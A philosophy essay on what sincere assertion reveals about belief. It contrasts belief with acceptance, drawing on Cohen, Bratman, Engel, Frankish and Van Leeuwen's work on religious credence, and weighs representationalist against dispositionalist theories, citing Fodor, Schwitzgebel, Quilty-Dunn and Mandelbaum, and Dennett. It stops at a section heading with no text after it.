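Bas van Fraassen made a similar distinction about science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. On his view, a scientist who accepts a theory has to believe only that it is empirically adequate, but she also commits herself to using it to design experiments and explain new findings. A physicist can therefore accept a theory of electrons while remaining agnostic about whether electrons, which nobody can see, exist. She will still tell her students, without qualification, that electrons have a negative charge. Her assertion expresses her acceptance of the theory, so the only belief her students can infer from it is that the theory is right about what people can observe.

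The philosopher Paul Horwich objected that a scientist who relies on a theory in all these ways has everything believing it involves. The physicist can use the theory every day without believing it if belief is, as Cohen says, a disposition to feel that something is true. But if a belief is whatever plays a certain role in reasoning and action, it is much harder to find anything she lacks.

In Michael Bratman's example about planning, a woman who wants to build a house has several estimates from contractors and isn't sure she can afford it. She accepts the highest estimates and works out whether she has enough money to start. She doesn't believe the house will cost that much. If she bet on the final cost, with the prize going to the closest guess, she would name a lower figure. But running out of money halfway through would be far worse than having some left over, so it makes sense for her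 to plan with a figure she thinks is too high. If she tells the bank "It will cost a million dollars", she expresses what Bratman calls acceptance in a context.

Acceptance of this kind need not conflict with what a person believes. Engel quotes Kant's example of a physician who must treat a patient in danger without knowing what the illness is. The physician judges from the symptoms that it is phthisis, an old name for tuberculosis, and treats the patient for it, while admitting that another doctor might come nearer the truth. He may think this diagnosis is the most likely one, but because he must act, he relies on it more firmly than his evidence alone would justify.

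Stalnaker uses "acceptance" more broadly than Cohen or Bratman. In *Inquiry* (1984), he says that accepting a proposition means treating it as true in one way or another, and he counts belief as one way of doing this, alongside presupposing, assuming and postulating. On this view, the builder and the physicist are ordinary cases of acceptance. An assertion then expresses acceptance in the broad sense, and a listener has to work out from the situation whether it also expresses belief. This is often easy. People who hear "Suppose the shop closes at six" know that they are hearing an assumption. It is harder once the assumption has been in use for a while and the speaker has dropped the word "suppose".

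### Attitudes that require language

Some philosophers separate belief from a second attitude that only language users can have. In *Rationality, Folk Psychology and the Belief-Opinion Distinction*, Gozzano describes Ronald de Sousa's 1971 proposal that people have attitudes on two levels. The lower level consists of beliefs held with degrees of confidence, which infants and animals also have. Gozzano imagines someone who holds out a black box with a hole in it, asks a listener to put her hand inside and promises that no scorpion will sting her. The listener might be fairly confident that the box is empty but worry that it contains a scorpion that doesn't sting. Her hesitation reveals this even though she affirms nothing.

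The upper level is what de Sousa calls assent, which means adding a sentence to those one takes to be true. People assent because they want the truth, a desire he calls "epistemic lust," and truth does not come in degrees. He compares assent to a bet. A person can assent to a claim she otherwise thinks unlikely, just as a gambler can put everything on a horse that will probably lose. An assertion expresses this assent but not the speaker's degree of confidence.

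In *Two Contrasts*, Dennett (1991) makes a similar distinction between belief and opinion. An opinion is a commitment to the truth of a particular sentence, or "linguistically infected belief", as Gozzano quotes him. A dog may believe that dinner is coming, but it has no opinions, because it has no sentences to commit to. Dennett uses the distinction to explain how broadly rational people can behave strangely. For example, a woman argues that smoking is dangerous while she lights a cigarette, and a man offers a single lottery ticket as security for a new-car loan. Dennett thinks that in each case something has gone wrong in the connection between the person's opinions and the beliefs that usually predict what people do. The smoker is expressing an opinion when she says that smoking is dangerous, and it would be unwise to predict from it that she will refuse the next cigarette.

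In *Belief, opinion and consciousness*, Clark criticises Dennett's distinction as an account of what separates human from animal thought. As Clark describes it, Dennett proposes that words merely make the contents of human minds artificially precise and determinate. Clark considers it a crucial error to explain the difference between human and animal thought by adding what amounts to an extra top level. Even if Clark is right about animals, the distinction could still be useful for interpreting what people say.

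If beliefs and desires already explain what people do, it is unclear how an opinion could affect anyone's behaviour. Keith Frankish answers this question in "The premising machine", a chapter of his book *Mind and Supermind* (2004). He starts from Cohen's definition and treats acceptance as a commitment to a policy of action, mostly the mental action of reasoning from the claim as a premise. Underneath this reasoning is a basic mind, whose beliefs are nonconscious, come in degrees and form without any decision. The policies guide action through these basic beliefs and desires.

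Suppose a man accepts that sugar is bad for him. When someone offers him cake, he reasons in silent speech that it contains sugar and that he should refuse it. This conclusion leads him to refuse only through a nonconscious belief and a nonconscious desire. He believes that he has committed himself to reasoning from the premise that sugar is bad for him, and that this commitment now requires him to refuse. He also wants to keep his commitments. If he wants the cake more, he eats it, even though he still accepts the premise.

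Frankish calls an acceptance a "superbelief" when a person holds it with high confidence and relies on it in her reasoning generally. The man's view of sugar may qualify, but the lawyer's premise doesn't, because she uses it only in court. Frankish (1998) had earlier called such states virtual beliefs and argued that forming them typically involves language. On his account, an ordinary sincere assertion expresses a superbelief, and a lawyer's assertion in court expresses a more limited acceptance. Neither directly expresses a basic belief, so a listener predicting what a speaker will do also has to consider how strongly the speaker wants to keep to her policies.

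In *Mind and Supermind*, a review of Frankish's book, Murphy (2005) doubts that the mind divides neatly into two levels. Frankish treats conscious belief as all or nothing and assigns degrees of confidence to the nonconscious level. Murphy replies that people can feel their confidence in a claim fall as they hear evidence against it and rise again when they think of a rebuttal. People also attribute unconscious beliefs to each other without mentioning degrees. Murphy adds that, on Frankish's view, one action may have two competing explanations, and that Frankish doesn't explain how the conscious level depends on the nonconscious one. In a later reply to another critic, Peter Carruthers, Frankish describes conscious attitudes as virtual ones that nonconscious attitudes partly realise.

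Murphy's objection about confidence is convincing, since people often say "I'm fairly sure" and seem to know what they are reporting. It counts against the claim that only nonconscious beliefs have degrees, but the explanation of how the man comes to refuse the cake doesn't depend on that claim.

### Does acceptance depend on belief?

Engel distinguishes three attitudes where Cohen has two. Belief proper is a dispositional state that comes in degrees, and acceptance is a practical attitude tied to a context. The third is holding a sentence true, which a person can do without understanding it. Engel imagines a reader who knows nothing about Chinese philosophy and finds this in an expert's book: "Zhuangzi's principle is that you cannot get a shi without having a cheng." She trusts the author, so she holds the sentence true, but she can't believe what it says because she doesn't know what a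 shi or a cheng is.

Any sentence "p" is true if and only if p, so a reader who grants that a sentence is true but denies believing what it says seems to be asserting one of Moore's absurd sentences, "p, but I don't believe that p." Engel replies that the reader's position isn't absurd, because she has one attitude to the sentence and lacks a different attitude to the proposition. Language learners are often in this position. A beginner may hold true "Wo hui shuo Fawen" because it is in the textbook, and find out only later that it means "I can speak French". Sperber's half-understood beliefs, such as Lisa's about female plants, are a milder case.

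On Engel's account, an assertion can therefore express any of the three attitudes. The beginner who recites the Mandarin sentence expresses only that she holds it true, the lawyer expresses acceptance, and someone who looks out of the window and says "It's raining" normally expresses a belief.

Engel nevertheless argues that acceptance rests on belief and is a kind of belief. In his later paper, he uses the example of Bratman's builder, arguing that she really accepts a claim about how likely the cost of the house is to exceed her own estimate, rather than the claim that it will cost a million dollars. She derives the claim she accepts from her degrees of belief, as a good statistician would. Engel places acceptance at the top of a scale that begins with vague feelings of conviction, and he counts everything on the scale as belief because it is correct if and only if it is true.

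Engel is surely right that the builder needs beliefs. She could not choose a cautious figure without some view of what houses cost, and the lawyer could not plead for her client without believing a great deal about trials. But acceptance can rest on beliefs without being a kind of belief, just as a promise can. Engel's test seems to exclude the lawyer. If her client did steal the car, a belief in his innocence is incorrect, yet accepting his innocence in court may be what she ought to do. Engel had already written in 1998 that acceptance aims at utility or success, and he admits that much of this debate is about terminology.

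### Religious credence

Alston used the distinction between belief and acceptance to explain religious faith. He thought that people who don't feel sure of the basic Christian doctrines could still accept them and live a fully Christian life on that basis. Neil Van Leeuwen makes a bolder claim about people who say without hesitation that they believe. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), he argues that the word "belief" covers two attitudes, much as "jade" covers two minerals. He compares Jennifer, who missed the news of Margaret Thatcher's death in April 2013 and believes she is alive, with Sam, a devout Christian who believes that Jesus Christ is alive. Jennifer has a factual belief, while Sam has what Van Leeuwen calls a religious credence, which is part of his identity. Both would express their attitude with the same kind of sentence, so we can't tell from assent alone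 which attitude a speaker has.

Van Leeuwen gives three marks of factual belief. People rely on their factual beliefs in every practical setting, draw on them when reasoning within other attitudes such as imagining, and tend to lose them when evidence contradicts them. Religious credences generally lack these marks. They influence what people think they ought to do, people elaborate on them freely, and they depend on the standing of special authorities. He places religious credences closer to fictional imagining than to factual belief, and says they share important features with Bratman's acceptance in a context.

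Some of Van Leeuwen's evidence comes from the Vezo of Madagascar. The anthropologist Rita Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris found that the Vezo treat their ancestors as existing and powerful when building tombs, interpreting dreams or explaining illnesses, but treat death as complete annihilation in other settings. Van Leeuwen also cites a study of people who left cults, in which a conflict of values set off the final stage of doubt in 71 per cent of cases, as when a member decided that the guru had behaved immorally. He also notes that people invent new details about gods and demons, whereas someone who believes that there are almonds in the cupboard does not invent the belief that they are roasted.

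The Vezo findings support him best, since they show people's answers to the same question changing with the setting. The figure about cults is weaker evidence. If a guru claims to be holy and then behaves badly, his behaviour is evidence against what he teaches, so members who leave for that reason may be responding to evidence.

Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, attacks the argument from context. He concludes from a large range of data that beliefs about ordinary matters of fact also guide people in some settings and not in others, while religious beliefs often guide them across settings. Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, reports that Levy explains such shifts by how fluent and intuitive a claim seems at the time, and rejects this explanation. If Levy's data are right, though, dependence on context alone can't separate religious credence from factual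 belief. Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, argues that religious and factual beliefs differ in what they are about but involve the same attitude.

It is unclear how many religious people Van Leeuwen's theory describes. His later book, *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), suggests that credence is typical, but the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he offers no systematic evidence of how common it is. The reviewer describes true believers who have a single map of the world with God's creation built into it, and who reject whatever conflicts with it. A true believer and one of Van Leeuwen's make-believers could recite the same creed with equal sincerity, so an observer would have to see whether each still relies on the creed when planning their savings or reading about fossils.

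## Is a belief a stored representation or a pattern of dispositions?

A true believer and one of Van Leeuwen's make-believers can recite the same creed with equal sincerity, but their attitudes differ. Representationalists look for the difference in what each person has stored and how it affects the rest of her thinking. Dispositionalists look for it in what each person would do, think and feel in various circumstances, regardless of what internal processes produce that pattern. Representationalists treat a sincere assertion as an effect of a belief, while dispositionalists treat readiness to make the assertion as part of having the belief.

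### Sentences in the head

Representationalism fits an ordinary way of thinking about memory. Schwitzgebel, a party to this dispute, gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on belief. Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then forgets about it for several days. While watching a video about molluscs with a daughter, Kai remembers the fact and tells her. It is natural to say that Kai stored something while reading and that it later helped cause the remark. Representationalists take this more or less literally. They hold that Kai believes garden snails are hermaphrodites because Kai has a representation with that content and can use it when drawing conclusions or making plans.

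Jerry Fodor thought that these representations were sentences in a "language of thought", an inner code that all humans share and that is not English or any other spoken language. The usual comparison is with a computer. When someone types 4 into cell A1 of a spreadsheet, the computer produces internal code that means "the value in A1 is 4". If column B is set to double column A, the computer then produces code that means "the value in B1 is 8" and displays an 8. Fodor thought that the human mind also thinks by producing new sentences from old ones, using its own rules and code.

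Philosophers often say, metaphorically, that a person who believes something has a sentence with that content in her "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, explain that the metaphor was meant to separate a representation from the attitude a person takes to it. If the inner sentence for "the shop closes at six" is in Ann's belief box, she believes that the shop closes at six, and if it is in her desire box, she wants it to. This separation explains why people can hope, doubt or fear whatever they can believe. They nevertheless dislike the metaphor because it suggests that all of a person's beliefs are stored together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people store their beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict each other.

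Fodor's main arguments for inner sentences concern the range of thoughts people can have. Thought is productive, meaning there is no obvious limit to how many different things a person can think. Most people have never considered whether elephants despise bowling, but they have no trouble doing so. Thought is also systematic, meaning anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can normally also think that the mouse sees the tiger. Both facts are easy to explain if thoughts consist of reusable parts, as sentences do.

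Connections between the thoughts people can have are harder to explain if thoughts have no parts. An animal might have one internal state whose function is to indicate rain and another, entirely unlike it, whose function is to indicate rain and wind together. The two states would have nothing in common except that both are supposed to indicate rain. If all human beliefs were like this, each new thought would require an entirely new state, and it would be a coincidence that people who can think about tigers seeing mice can also think about mice seeing tigers.

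However, these arguments show at most that representations have parts, and maps have parts too. A mapmaker can combine the same symbols in indefinitely many ways, and symbols that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. David Lewis, Elisabeth Camp and others have argued that some or all beliefs are more like maps than sentences. One advantage of maps is that a single change updates many things at once. If someone moves the mountain five kilometres north on a map, its distance from the coast and the direction of the hike to the oasis change too. Someone who stores separate sentences has to infer each of these changes, and people don't seem to be constantly making so many inferences.

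Sentences are better suited than maps to beliefs that are vague or inconsistent. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open the number and shape of the lakes, but it is hard to draw a map without specifying both. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south and that the two were roughly parallel. He could have stored these beliefs as three sentences, but no single map could show all three.

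Beliefs need not all be stored in the same format. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend representationalism but think that people store information in many formats, including images, smells and sounds. For example, a woman knows what her friend looks like, but her best description of him would also fit many people she would never mistake for him. If they are right, even honest and articulate people can't put everything they believe into words, so their assertions give an incomplete picture of their beliefs.

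### Fewer than a thousand planets

Most adults would agree at once that the solar system has fewer than a thousand planets, though few have ever considered it. They would agree just as quickly that it has fewer than 1,001, fewer than 1,002, and so on without end. It seems natural to say that they believed all this before anyone asked, even though nobody can have stored a separate sentence for each number.

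Representationalists usually respond by distinguishing explicit from implicit beliefs. A person explicitly believes something if she has stored a representation with that content, such as "there are eight planets". She implicitly believes something if she hasn't stored it but can swiftly derive it from what she has stored, as she can derive that there are fewer than a thousand planets. Someone who thinks beliefs are structured like maps may not need the distinction here, since a mental map of the solar system with eight planets already represents that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on.

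Schwitzgebel argues in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) that the distinction creates more problems than it solves. One difficulty is that people can quickly derive things they don't seem to believe yet. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Someone who knows this rule can work out within seconds that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But before she does the sum, she doesn't seem to believe it and is only disposed to come to believe it. A representationalist could require a faster derivation, since the answer about the planets takes no noticeable effort. But speed is a matter of degree, so any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

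Another difficulty is deciding which beliefs are explicit. Schwitzgebel imagines Cynthia, who has four bottles of a cheap beer called Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager there, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and so on. If her beliefs about the beer vary along nine dimensions, such as brand, number, price and location, with ten possible values for each, she has a billion of them. Storing even one per cent would require ten million representations about the beer alone. Nearly all these beliefs must then be implicit, and it is hard to say why she would have stored "there is beer in the fridge" rather than "there is Lucky Lager in the fridge".

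Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already treated this as an experimental question. Inference takes time, so, other things being equal, people should judge a stored claim faster than one they have to infer. Someone who has stored "there are eight planets" should confirm it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that reaction times alone can't settle the matter. Recalling the password for a rarely visited website may take longer than judging whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents named Bush, even though the password is stored and the comparison is new. Schwitzgebel doubts that such tests could ever separate storage from everything else that affects speed, such as how long a sentence takes to read.

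The prediction about reaction times is reasonable but would be hard to test on Cynthia. "There is beer in the fridge" and "there is Lucky Lager in the fridge" differ in length and in how common their words are, so she could judge one faster than the other for reasons unrelated to what she has stored. An experimenter would have to match the sentences closely, or teach people new facts and control what they heard.

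Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that only stored representations are beliefs in the literal sense. So when someone says "yes" to the sentence about a thousand planets, she may be reporting a conclusion she reached on hearing the question rather than a belief she already had. On the broader view that includes implicit beliefs, she believed it all along. She would say "yes" in either case, and for most purposes the difference doesn't matter.

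Sometimes a claim that describes someone's behaviour can't be derived from anything she has stored. Dennett discusses a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early. Nothing in its instructions refers to this tendency, which arises from how its many specific strategies combine. A person might similarly tend always to trust people with deep voices, without storing any sentence from which that tendency follows. A representationalist can deny that she believes deep-voiced people are trustworthy, but then has to explain away a pattern that looks very much like belief. Accepting that she believes it just because she behaves that way comes close to dispositionalism.

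### What beliefs typically do

Representing something is not enough for believing it, since people also represent what they hope for or imagine. Many philosophers explain what makes a state a belief using functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects. People define a hard drive in a similar way, by what it does for a computer. It can be made of plastic or steel and use magnets or lasers, as long as it stores data that the computer can retrieve.

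Few functionalists have spelled out which causes and effects define belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists four that they often mention, each of which holds only typically:

1. **Inference.** A woman believes that the shop closes at six on Tuesdays and that today is Tuesday. If she thinks about both, she comes to believe that it closes at six today, unless she is already committed to denying it.
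2. **Perception.** If she looks at a red shirt in good light, she comes to believe that it is red.
3. **Action.** If she believes that leaving now would get her to the shop in time, and she wants to get there and has no stronger desire against it, she forms the intention to leave.
4. **Sincere assertion.** If she believes that the shop closes at six and circumstances favour saying what she thinks, she says so.

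Assertion is only one part of a belief's functional role. Brian Loar, one of the few who worked out a detailed functional account, gave more weight to perception and action than to inference and assertion. On such an account, a dog that sees its dinner and runs towards it has a state that plays much of the role of a belief, although the dog never asserts anything. A state that made someone repeat a sentence but didn't affect her plans would play much less of that role.

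Functionalism is compatible with several views of what beliefs are. Fodor combined it with representationalism by holding that inner sentences play the causal roles that define beliefs. Dispositionalists can be functionalists who define a belief only by its effects, such as action and assertion, and not by how it arose. Combining functionalism with representationalism raises a difficulty, however, because what a state represents may depend on its history, as Dretske thought it did for the magnets in marine bacteria. Two people's states could then have the same causes and effects today but represent different things, because the states evolved or were learned for different purposes.

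Functionalists also disagree about how to identify the typical causes and effects of belief. Common-sense functionalists rely on what everybody knows, for example that someone who sees an elephant grazing in front of her will believe that an elephant is there. Psychofunctionalists rely on what scientists discover. In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum compare belief with gold. People picked out gold by its colour and weight long before chemists discovered what it was, and those discoveries settle whether a shiny lump is gold. Similarly, everyday talk of belief may only be a starting point, and psychologists may find that belief behaves in ways nobody expected.

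Porot and Mandelbaum report that the effect of remifentanil, a powerful painkiller used in surgery, depended on whether people believed they were receiving it. Believing they were receiving it doubled their relief, and believing they were not eliminated it, even though they were still being given the drug. Porot and Mandelbaum also cite a study in which smokers' beliefs about whether their cigarettes contained nicotine changed activity in a brain region involved in learning from rewards, as evidence that beliefs in such studies affect more than what people say about how they feel.

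Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main example is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they learn or do conflicts with what they believe. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people spent time turning knobs, a task designed to be boring. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell others waiting outside that it had been fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so people who thought of themselves as decent and had lied for $1 relieved their discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

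If this explanation is correct, assertion can cause belief as well as result from it, which no one would expect from the four typical roles. The experiment also depends on assent, because the researchers learned what people believed about the task by asking them to rate it. Psychofunctionalists who use such studies to find out what belief is must already assume that ratings are a fair guide to belief. That assumption may be reasonable, and researchers can check it against other measures, as in the nicotine study. But a science of belief can't start without trusting what people say.

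### Rudolfo and the dispositionalists

The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the appeal of dispositionalism with the case of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. He says that a field goal is worth three points and groans when his team misses one. Nobody knows what is inside his head. Most people would still say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, and they would not feel that they had to look inside his head first.

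A representationalist might reply that nothing could behave as Rudolfo does without representations much like ours. Even if this is true, dispositionalists can still hold that believing consists in the pattern of behaviour and that representations matter to belief only because they produce that pattern.

A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits in a dry jar. Traditional dispositionalists, such as R. B. Braithwaite and Ruth Barcan Marcus, held that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, such as assenting to it, showing surprise if it turns out to be false, and relying on it in carrying out plans. Many of them hoped to explain beliefs entirely in terms of observable behaviour.

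Roderick Chisholm (1957) raised the best-known objection to this project. A man who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep the rain off. Someone who likes getting wet will leave it at home. The dispositionalist therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires to say correctly what a person who believes it is raining will do. She can't replace these with descriptions of the behaviour they cause, because that behaviour depends on still other beliefs and desires. Beliefs with little practical relevance pose a further problem. An American who never travels may believe that there is at least one church in Nice, but he would do hardly anything because of it.

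Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, revives dispositionalism by giving up on trying to reduce belief to behaviour. He compares beliefs to character traits. A hot-tempered man gets angry at small provocations, feels frustrated quickly and is slow to cool off after a fight. Having a hot temper is just matching this profile well enough. Schwitzgebel calls such a profile a dispositional stereotype and thinks every belief has one.

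The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge contains three sorts of disposition. Some are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer or saying "There's beer in the fridge" to a thirsty guest. Others are phenomenal and concern conscious experience, such as feeling surprised to find the fridge empty or saying silently to oneself that there is beer in it. The rest are cognitive, which are tendencies to move from one state of mind to another, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Someone with all of these dispositions has the belief, someone with none of them lacks it, and someone with only some of them may be in between.

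Schwitzgebel can accept Chisholm's point, since he doesn't object to mentioning other beliefs and desires. Every disposition in the stereotype holds only if other things are equal. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but keep quiet about it because he is stingy, or because a gunman has told him to. These circumstances excuse his silence, so it doesn't count against his having the belief. If Joe denies having any beer and isn't lying, confused about the question or under pressure, he has no excuse, and it is natural to conclude that he doesn't realise it is there. Schwitzgebel thinks no rule can separate all the excuses from the real exceptions, but he points out that scientific generalisations have the same problem. For example, a river erodes the outer bank at a bend, provided that the river isn't frozen and the bank isn't too hard.

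On this account, neither saying something nor feeling that it is true is enough for belief. Schwitzgebel denies that silently and wholeheartedly assenting to a sentence comes close to guaranteeing belief, because people sometimes assent to what they don't understand and sometimes deceive themselves. He imagines a child who has read, for a test, that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but who isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Schwitzgebel thinks we can say she believes this if we want to know how she will do on a quiz about dates, but we might not say so if we want to know what she understands about history. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but different parts of it matter to us. He treats Kripke's Pierre similarly, as someone who has only some of the dispositions typical of believing that London is ugly.

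### The intentional stance

Dennett also starts from patterns of behaviour, but asks what an observer can predict by attributing beliefs. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, the observer applies the laws of nature, for example to predict a diver's path to the water. From the design stance, the observer assumes that something will work as it should, for example to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise as she runs uphill. From the intentional stance, the observer attributes beliefs and desires to a person and assumes that she will act rationally on them.

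Heddy, for example, boards up her windows, telephones several people and buys tins of food. Someone who knew only the physics of her body could hardly guess what she would do next, and would struggle to see what these actions had in common. But if Heddy believes that a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe, her actions make sense together, and one can predict that she will probably fill the bath with water too. According to Dennett, having a belief is just behaving in a pattern that an observer can explain and predict in this way. Davidson's interpreter, who works out beliefs and meanings together, closely resembles Dennett's observer.

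Dennett holds that these patterns are real, so beliefs are not just a useful fiction. He thinks beliefs are real in the way that the equator or a centre of gravity is. There is no red stripe across the Congo, but "the Congo lies on the equator" truly describes how the country is placed on a spinning planet. Likewise, "Heddy believes a hurricane may be coming" truly describes how she acts and would act, even if no inner sentence corresponds to it. Critics may find this too weak, since mountains are real in a way that equators are not. Dennett also accepts that a good enough chess machine would have beliefs, provided its moves were hard to predict from its program but easy to predict by treating it as a player who wants to protect its queen.

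On Dennett's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a person has a belief if an observer could capture the pattern, even if no observer does. Heddy would believe that a hurricane was coming even if she lived alone on an island. Porot and Mandelbaum suggest that for interpretationists, a person has a belief if somebody attributes it to her. A person to whom nobody had ever attributed a belief would then have none, even if she often attributed beliefs to others. This would be absurd, but it doesn't follow from Dennett's view.

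A harder problem is that two interpretations may work equally well. Dennett accepts that there may then be no fact about which is correct. Curry, a more recent interpretationist, argues instead that the facts are objective but relative to a perspective. In his example, a parishioner believes one thing in relation to a priest and a different thing in relation to a deacon. If Curry is right, anyone who asks what the parishioner's words reveal about his beliefs must also say from whose perspective.

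### Does dispositionalism explain anything?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's basic complaint is that dispositionalists describe what believers do without explaining it. They raise this problem first for causation. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass. Something has to hit it, and the glass breaks because of how its material is put together. If beliefs are dispositions, something must similarly underlie them and cause what believers do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that it can't be a type of brain state, because no single type seems to correspond to any given belief. That leaves mental representations. But if representations do everything beliefs are supposed to do, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see little reason to deny that the representations are the beliefs.

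In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel replies by comparing belief to extraversion. Something in an extravert's head explains why she enjoys parties, but it doesn't follow that she has a switch in there set to "E". Even if scientists found such a switch, being an extravert would still consist in how a person acts and feels. Schwitzgebel grants that everyone who believes something may have a representation with that content, but he sees no reason to define belief that way before anyone has shown that they do.

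Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't think traits explain very much. Knowing that someone is conscientious helps us predict that she will wash her dishes, but her conscientiousness isn't a part of her mind that interacts with other parts to move her hands. They think beliefs are parts of this kind, because beliefs combine in reasoning. A man who believes that all tigers have stripes and that the animal in front of him is a tiger will conclude that it has stripes. It is easier to see how two stored representations could combine to produce a third than how two dispositions could.

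Several experiments support the idea that the form of a representation affects what people do. In a study from the 1950s, people sorted playing cards. Those told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the extra "not" in the second group's representation of the task. In another experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a 3 too briefly to notice it. They became quicker to respond to an 8. An unnoticed 8 didn't make them quicker to respond to a 3, which suggests that they were unconsciously reasoning from the "if" part of the sentence to the "then" part.

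A dispositionalist could point out that the two groups of card sorters differ in their dispositions, such as how long they hesitate and what they mutter. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want to know where those dispositions come from, and a structured representation of the instructions is a good explanation. The results are less informative about standing beliefs, because the people in both studies had just read or heard a sentence and may still have had its wording in mind. Their situation differs from Kai's belief about snails after several days, and differs even more from anyone's belief that there are fewer than a thousand planets.

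The complaint about explanation is especially clear in Pierre's case. A representationalist can say that Pierre has two representations of London and doesn't know that they stand for the same city. This resembles Salmon's theory, on which Pierre grasps one proposition under two guises. Schwitzgebel can describe everything Pierre would say and do in French and in English, but that doesn't explain why his dispositions divide as they do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that beliefs can be true or false, whereas it is strange to call a disposition such as fragility false. This objection seems less serious, because a dispositionalist can say that a belief is true when the proposition that identifies its stereotype is true, though she must then explain what connects the stereotype to that proposition.

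Much of the dispute concerns whether "belief" is a word like "gold", which applies to things because of their inner structure, or like "extravert", which applies to people because of their dispositions. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel gives a practical argument for the second view. Suppose Trina and Jordan would both refuse to wear plaid dungarees, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of anyone who bought a pair. Scientists discover that Jordan's mind has an unusual inner structure and decide that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan only "schmelieves" it. People choosing a birthday present would still want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks that word would be the useful one, and that its meaning is what we should have meant by "belief" all along. He adds that a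 theory tied to the details of human minds would rule out aliens or artificial systems having beliefs before anyone had looked at what they do.

The argument is convincing about everyday use, but a psychologist who studies how people change their minds may need a narrower concept. If dissonance works on stored representations, a concept that covers both Trina and Jordan might support no general laws about dissonance. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept a narrower concept, though they admit that any scientifically respectable version of representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what. In 2002, Schwitzgebel presented his account as a supplement to representational ones and expected each to work better for some purposes. He later became more combative, and used the title *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* for a 2023 paper defending his view.

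### Socrates and the hemlock

Moore and Botterill argue against the idea that beliefs have stereotypes. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would not drink from it, but Socrates was certain that his cup did, and he drank it. As Chisholm pointed out, what someone does because of a belief always depends on what else she believes and wants. Moore and Botterill think that calling the exceptions "excused" doesn't answer Chisholm's point, because in most cases there is no normal response for the exceptions to depart from.

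One way to divide beliefs is by how they connect with desires. A few customarily lead to a particular action. People who believe it is raining usually take an umbrella, because most people want to stay dry. The custom depends on shared tastes as well as the belief, so someone who thought alcohol contaminated her home would act on the belief that there was beer in the fridge by throwing it out. Other beliefs often lead to action, but in no standard way. A man who believes it is 6.30 in the morning may leap out of bed to catch a train or pull the duvet back over his head. Many beliefs hardly connect with action at all, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena.

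People who believe that Napoleon died on St Helena have little in common except that they will say so if someone asks and they want to be informative. Moore and Botterill call this a "lamentably thin" stereotype, and it would not apply to animals, which can't speak. They conclude that beliefs are information and that what people do with the information depends on their other attitudes. They compare defining a belief by the responses it leads to with defining the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes on foot, by car and by every other means of transport.

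Schwitzgebel's more recent paper suggests a possible answer to Moore and Botterill, though it doesn't address them directly. A woman who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel treats her disposition to wear them in such unusual circumstances as part of finding them hideous, not as an exception to the stereotype. Stereotypes are therefore open-ended, and ordinary people can extend them to new situations without a list. He could similarly say that believing a cup contains hemlock includes being disposed to drink from it if one has resolved to die by hemlock.

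This answers the charge that people with unusual desires are counterexamples. But it raises the question of how ordinary people know what belongs in the stereotype. They seem to start from the woman's belief that the dungarees are hideous and ask what someone with her aims would do. If so, the content of the belief explains why the dispositions belong together, as Moore and Botterill claim. But it doesn't follow that she has a stored representation with exactly that content. A dispositionalist can let observers use the content to describe the pattern, much as Dennett does, and leave open what produces it.

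### What an assertion shows on each theory

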